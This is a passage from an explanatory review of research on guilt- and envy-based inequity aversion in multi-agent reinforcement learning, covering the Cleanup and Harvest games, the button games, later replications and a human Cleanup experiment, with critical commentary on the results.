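Hughes and colleagues also checked whether their penalties produce behaviour seen in experiments with people. In the dictator game, one person receives some money and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger. Most people give between 10% and 50%, whereas a selfish person would give nothing.

The researchers built three small games for two agents. The agents are in separate rooms and can affect each other only if one of them presses a button. Each game ends when no apples are left.

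| Game | Apples at the start | Who has the button | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictate apples | All in the left room | Left agent | Moves all uneaten apples to the right room |
| Give apples | Twice as many on the left as on the right | Left agent | Adds apples on the right and takes none from the left |
| Take apples | Twice as many on the left as on the right | Right agent | Removes all uneaten apples from the left room |

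Pressing never earns an agent any apples, and the selfish baseline behaved accordingly. Agents with guilt pressed significantly more often than the baseline in Give apples and Dictate apples. Agents with envy pressed in Take apples, destroying the richer agent's apples.

Dictate apples is the hardest of these tests because an agent that presses the button gives up apples it could have eaten. In the other two games, an agent loses nothing by pressing, so even a very weak dislike of inequality gives it a reason to press. In Dictate apples, an agent can also vary the size of its gift by eating some of the apples before sending the rest across.

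The original Fehr–Schmidt formula poorly predicts the range of gifts people make in the dictator game. Because its penalties are linear, a dictator with β above 0.5 should split the money equally and one with β below 0.5 should keep it all. In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, 60% of dictators gave something in between. They suggested fixing this with a nonlinear guilt penalty. Hughes and colleagues kept the linear penalty and compared how often agents pressed the button. This comparison shows that guilt can make an agent give up apples, but not whether its gifts are as varied as people's.

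## What the penalty achieved, where it failed and how later tests bear on it

In the full five-player games, guilt and envy each worked in only one of the two. Hughes and colleagues compared groups with each penalty to the selfish baseline:

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Large gain, but only if nearly all the agents are guilty | Small gain with all five agents guilty |
| Envy | No gain | Large gain, even with one envious agent in five, but heavy losses to fines |

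In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents learned an arrangement in which two of them consistently cleaned a lot of waste. These groups earned far more than groups of selfish agents, without needing fines. Envious agents did no better than selfish ones.

In Harvest, the researchers counted the apples eaten and measured sustainability, which they defined as the average step on which agents ate them. A group that harvests at a steady rate for 1,000 steps scores about 500 for sustainability, while a group that strips the map early scores much lower. Five guilty agents did slightly better than selfish agents on both measures. A single envious agent made a much larger difference, because it fined agents that took too much and so kept the apples growing. Restraint by one agent would probably not have been enough, just as it was not enough in the OpenHarvest games of Guo and colleagues.

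Each fine reduced the group's collective return by the equivalent of 51 apples, so twenty fines cancelled out more than a thousand apples. Groups with envy therefore ate far more apples than their collective return suggests. Hughes and colleagues call this way of cooperating "grossly inefficient" and compare it to laboratory experiments in which people punish one another.

### Why the two games need different penalties

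Hughes and colleagues explain the pattern by what cooperation requires in each game. In Cleanup, a cooperator has to go and clean, which is the fastest way for a guilty agent to reduce its penalty. A fine may push an agent to try something new, but it doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, a cooperator has to hold back, and a fine that arrives just as an agent overeats discourages overeating directly. Guilt is a noisier signal in Harvest because it depends on where the apples are, which changes quickly.

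According to the appendix, guilt can sustain cooperation but not start it, so it works only if several agents already cooperate early in training. The appendix reports this early cooperation in Cleanup but not in Harvest, where agents first learn to defect. Envy, by contrast, works only if there are defectors to fine. The appendix also suggests two reasons why fines might fall mainly on defectors. Envious agents avoid fining one another because the target may retaliate, and in Harvest, an agent that keeps away from the punisher may leave apples alone as a result.

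These explanations are plausible, but they were fitted to four results from two games. Cleanup and Harvest differ in many ways, including the map layout and whether apples are present at the start, so researchers would need a third and fourth game to tell which difference matters.

### The delay test

To test whether the penalty works as an early warning, Hughes and colleagues delayed it. Guilt then no longer helped in Cleanup, and envy no longer led to effective policing in Harvest.

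Timing therefore matters, as it should if the penalty helps with temporal credit assignment. But a late penalty can also discourage the wrong behavior. If a guilty agent eats a lot of apples and then goes to the river, the penalty for eating may arrive while the agent is cleaning, and the agent may learn to clean less. Almost any useful reward signal would stop working if it arrived after the wrong action, so the test is only weak evidence that the penalty mainly helps by bridging the long gap between overeating and its consequences.

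### How large the gains were

The 2018 paper presents its training results as curves. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists final collective returns, next to those of agents that get extra reward for influencing others. An agent measures its influence by considering other actions it could have taken and working out how much they would have changed what another agent was likely to do.

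| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish baseline | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, with a learned model of the other agents | 392 | 588 |

Agents with inequity aversion scored about three times as much as the baseline in Cleanup and 55% more in Harvest. The table doesn't list which penalty was used, but it was presumably guilt in Cleanup and envy in Harvest. Every version of the influence reward beat inequity aversion in one game and lost to it in the other. Influence agents have the practical advantage of not needing to know the others' rewards.

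The comparison is rough because the inequity aversion scores come from the 2018 study, while the others come from new training runs with the best settings found in a search. For Harvest, both studies also reported scores only for runs in which every agent learned to collect apples. Excluding the other runs is sensible, since they produce a high collective return because one fewer agent is eating.

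The baseline also depends on the training method. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018), selfish agents scored about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. A group scores about 400 in Harvest when everyone collects apples as fast as possible, so the baseline of 485 is not much better than that.

The social influence paper also tested agents that valued the other agents' rewards as well as their own. This raised the collective return in both games but left the rewards very unequal. In Cleanup, every group that scored more than 20 had at least one agent that earned nothing or lost points.

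*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) reports similar inequality in a seven-player Cleanup. When all agents learned from the group's total reward, only two harvested, and the group ate about 40 apples per episode. The researchers then trained the agents to maximise the sum of the logarithms of everyone's expected returns, which makes an extra apple count for more if it goes to an agent with a low return. The group then ate about 120 and shared them much more evenly. A fairness objective can therefore also increase the total harvest. But these episodes lasted only 100 steps, and the study did not test the Fehr–Schmidt penalty.

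### Exploitation, selected settings and unequal players

In the final paper, Hughes and colleagues concede that guilty agents are easy to exploit, a point Reviewer 1 had raised at NIPS. Guilt doesn't lower an agent's reward when it is behind, so a selfish agent can benefit from guilty agents' cleaning without provoking any response. As selfish agents pull ahead, each guilty agent is also ahead of fewer others and has less reason to clean. This is probably why guilt works only when nearly the whole group has it.

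All the measures in the published paper describe the group as a whole, so they don't show what each type of agent earns in a mixed group, which the reviewer had asked about.

Reviewer 2 thought the results looked like "cherry-picking" from selected games and settings. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer agreed with Reviewer 1 that the method could apply to a wide range of problems, and adjusted the score. The charge is partly unfair, because the paper reports the combinations that failed as well as those that worked. But the researchers chose the penalty weights by trying many values, and they acknowledge that the mix of agents is another setting to get right. Someone facing a new dilemma would not know in advance whether to use five guilty agents or one envious one, and the wrong choice might achieve nothing.

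Hughes and colleagues expected the mix to matter especially in games where players' outcomes are asymmetric. *Fairness over Equality* gives an example of what can go wrong. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, one prisoner has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If this prisoner defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets five years and the cooperator gets three. Because the penalty compares raw outcomes, it applies guilt to the exploited cooperator, who has the shorter sentence, and envy to the defector.

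The proposed remedy is to rescale each agent's smoothed reward to the range between its own lowest and highest values so far:

rescaled reward = (current − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Rescaling the example's payoffs in the same way gives the defector a score of 1, its best possible outcome, and the cooperator a score of 0, its worst. In versions of the games with unequal agents, the full method, which also weights agents differently, led to cooperation sooner than the original penalty did.

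### Whether such motives could evolve

Hughes and colleagues built inequity aversion into their agents and left open whether it could emerge by itself. Wang and colleagues, including Hughes and Leibo, tested this in both games. Each agent had a small neural network that turned all five players' smoothed rewards into an intrinsic reward. The agents learned to play as usual, while the networks evolved more slowly in a population of 50 agents. More successful networks replaced less successful ones, and small random changes added variety.

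At first, the researchers put agents in random groups and judged each network by its own agent's return. The resulting agents did no better than selfish ones in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest, because the networks tended to evolve selfishly. Cooperation evolved when the researchers grouped agents with others that had recently been about as cooperative. It also evolved in random groups when all five players shared one network and the researchers judged that network by the group's total return. Agents with shared networks scored about as well as agents trained with the 2018 penalty.

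It isn't clear that the agents evolved inequity aversion, though. Wang and colleagues interpret the final Cleanup network as simply making other agents' rewards rewarding, which is closer to altruism than to guilt. The Harvest network was more complex, with two large weights of opposite sign. This difference supports the 2018 finding that the two games need different motives, but it doesn't establish that the Fehr–Schmidt formula is the right one for either. If inequity aversion is to explain human cooperation, the explanation also has to include some kind of group selection or sorting that let the aversion spread.

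### A weak replication with two players

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) got much worse results from inequity aversion in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, which they posted in July 2026 in the format of a 2022 conference. Their own method makes agents value both high future returns for others and an even distribution of those returns. They trained agents in pairs. In Cleanup, they ran each method ten times and made the game harder by having the cleaning beam fail half the time. In Harvest, they used a single random seed. The scores are the pair's total reward per step.

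| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Joint reward | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Wei and colleagues' method | 0.31 | 0.72 |

In Cleanup, inequity-averse pairs shared the apples more evenly than selfish pairs but cleaned no more. Wei and colleagues think the free-rider mainly left some apples for the cleaner. Their interpretation fits poorly with the 2018 explanation that cleaning is the fastest way to reduce guilt, because an agent can also reduce its lead by eating fewer apples.

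However, the study is a weak replication because having only two players changes the dilemma in each game. In all ten selfish runs of Cleanup, one agent cleaned and the other harvested, so even selfish pairs avoided the collapse typical of selfish groups of five. In Harvest, selfish pairs already had an equality score of 0.99 out of 1, so a penalty for inequality had almost nothing to correct. A pair also cannot reproduce the main 2018 result for Harvest, in which one envious agent restrained four others.

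Wei and colleagues used A2C, a close relative of A3C, and inequity-aversion weights that suit one learning algorithm may not suit another. They don't report the weights they used. They also say the penalty compares rewards at the previous time step, which, if meant literally, leaves out the smoothing that the 2018 version relies on. The inequity-averse agents' scores in Cleanup varied so much between runs that their lead of 0.02 over selfish agents is meaningless, and their deficit in Harvest comes from one seed. Their study gives good reason to doubt that the penalty works in a new setting without retuning, but not to doubt that it worked in the original one.

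### People playing Cleanup

Hughes and Leibo, who led the 2018 study, later ran an experiment with Zhu and other colleagues to find out what makes people cooperate in Cleanup. They recruited 120 people and put them in 24 groups of five. Each group played 14 episodes of about two minutes, seven with identifiable players and seven with anonymous players. Half the groups played the anonymous episodes first.

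In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, a player's four partners all looked the same, and the screen showed only the player's own bar. Players could see their own earnings but not the others'. Participants received half a penny per point, up to a limit.

| Average per group | Identifiable | Anonymous |
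|---|---|---|
| Points earned | 1,227 | 982 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 |

Under anonymity, points fell by 20% and cleaning by 15%, so the researchers' claim that anonymity "destroys" cooperation is too strong. Groups whose members were identifiable also took turns at the river more, and groups that took turns more tended to earn more.

To model these results, the researchers kept the two-sided form of the inequality penalty but applied it to cleaning instead of rewards. Their agents received a large penalty for cleaning less than the group average and a small one for cleaning more. Groups of these agents earned 604 points when identifiable and 339 when anonymous. Part of that gap results from the model's design, because the researchers simulated anonymity by adding noise to the cleaning information used in the penalty.

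Hughes, Zhu and colleagues argue that anonymity should not affect a motive based only on the distribution of rewards, such as the 2018 penalty, because such a motive doesn't depend on who has which reward. If they are right, inequity aversion cannot explain why people cleaned more when others could identify them, which counts against it as a complete account of human cooperation in Cleanup. The stated purpose of the 2018 paper was to explain human cooperation. People may still dislike inequality as well. Guilt could have kept the anonymous groups cleaning for 337 steps, but so could self-interest, since a lone cleaner ate more apples than a defector among defectors.

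The argument also depends on players knowing one another's rewards. The 2018 agents received this information at every step, but the participants had to watch who was eating, which is harder when four players look alike. Even a participant who cared only about money and equality might therefore play differently when players were anonymous, and an envious player would struggle to tell whom to fine. The experiment has no bearing on Harvest, which the participants did not play, or on whether the penalty makes artificial agents cooperate.
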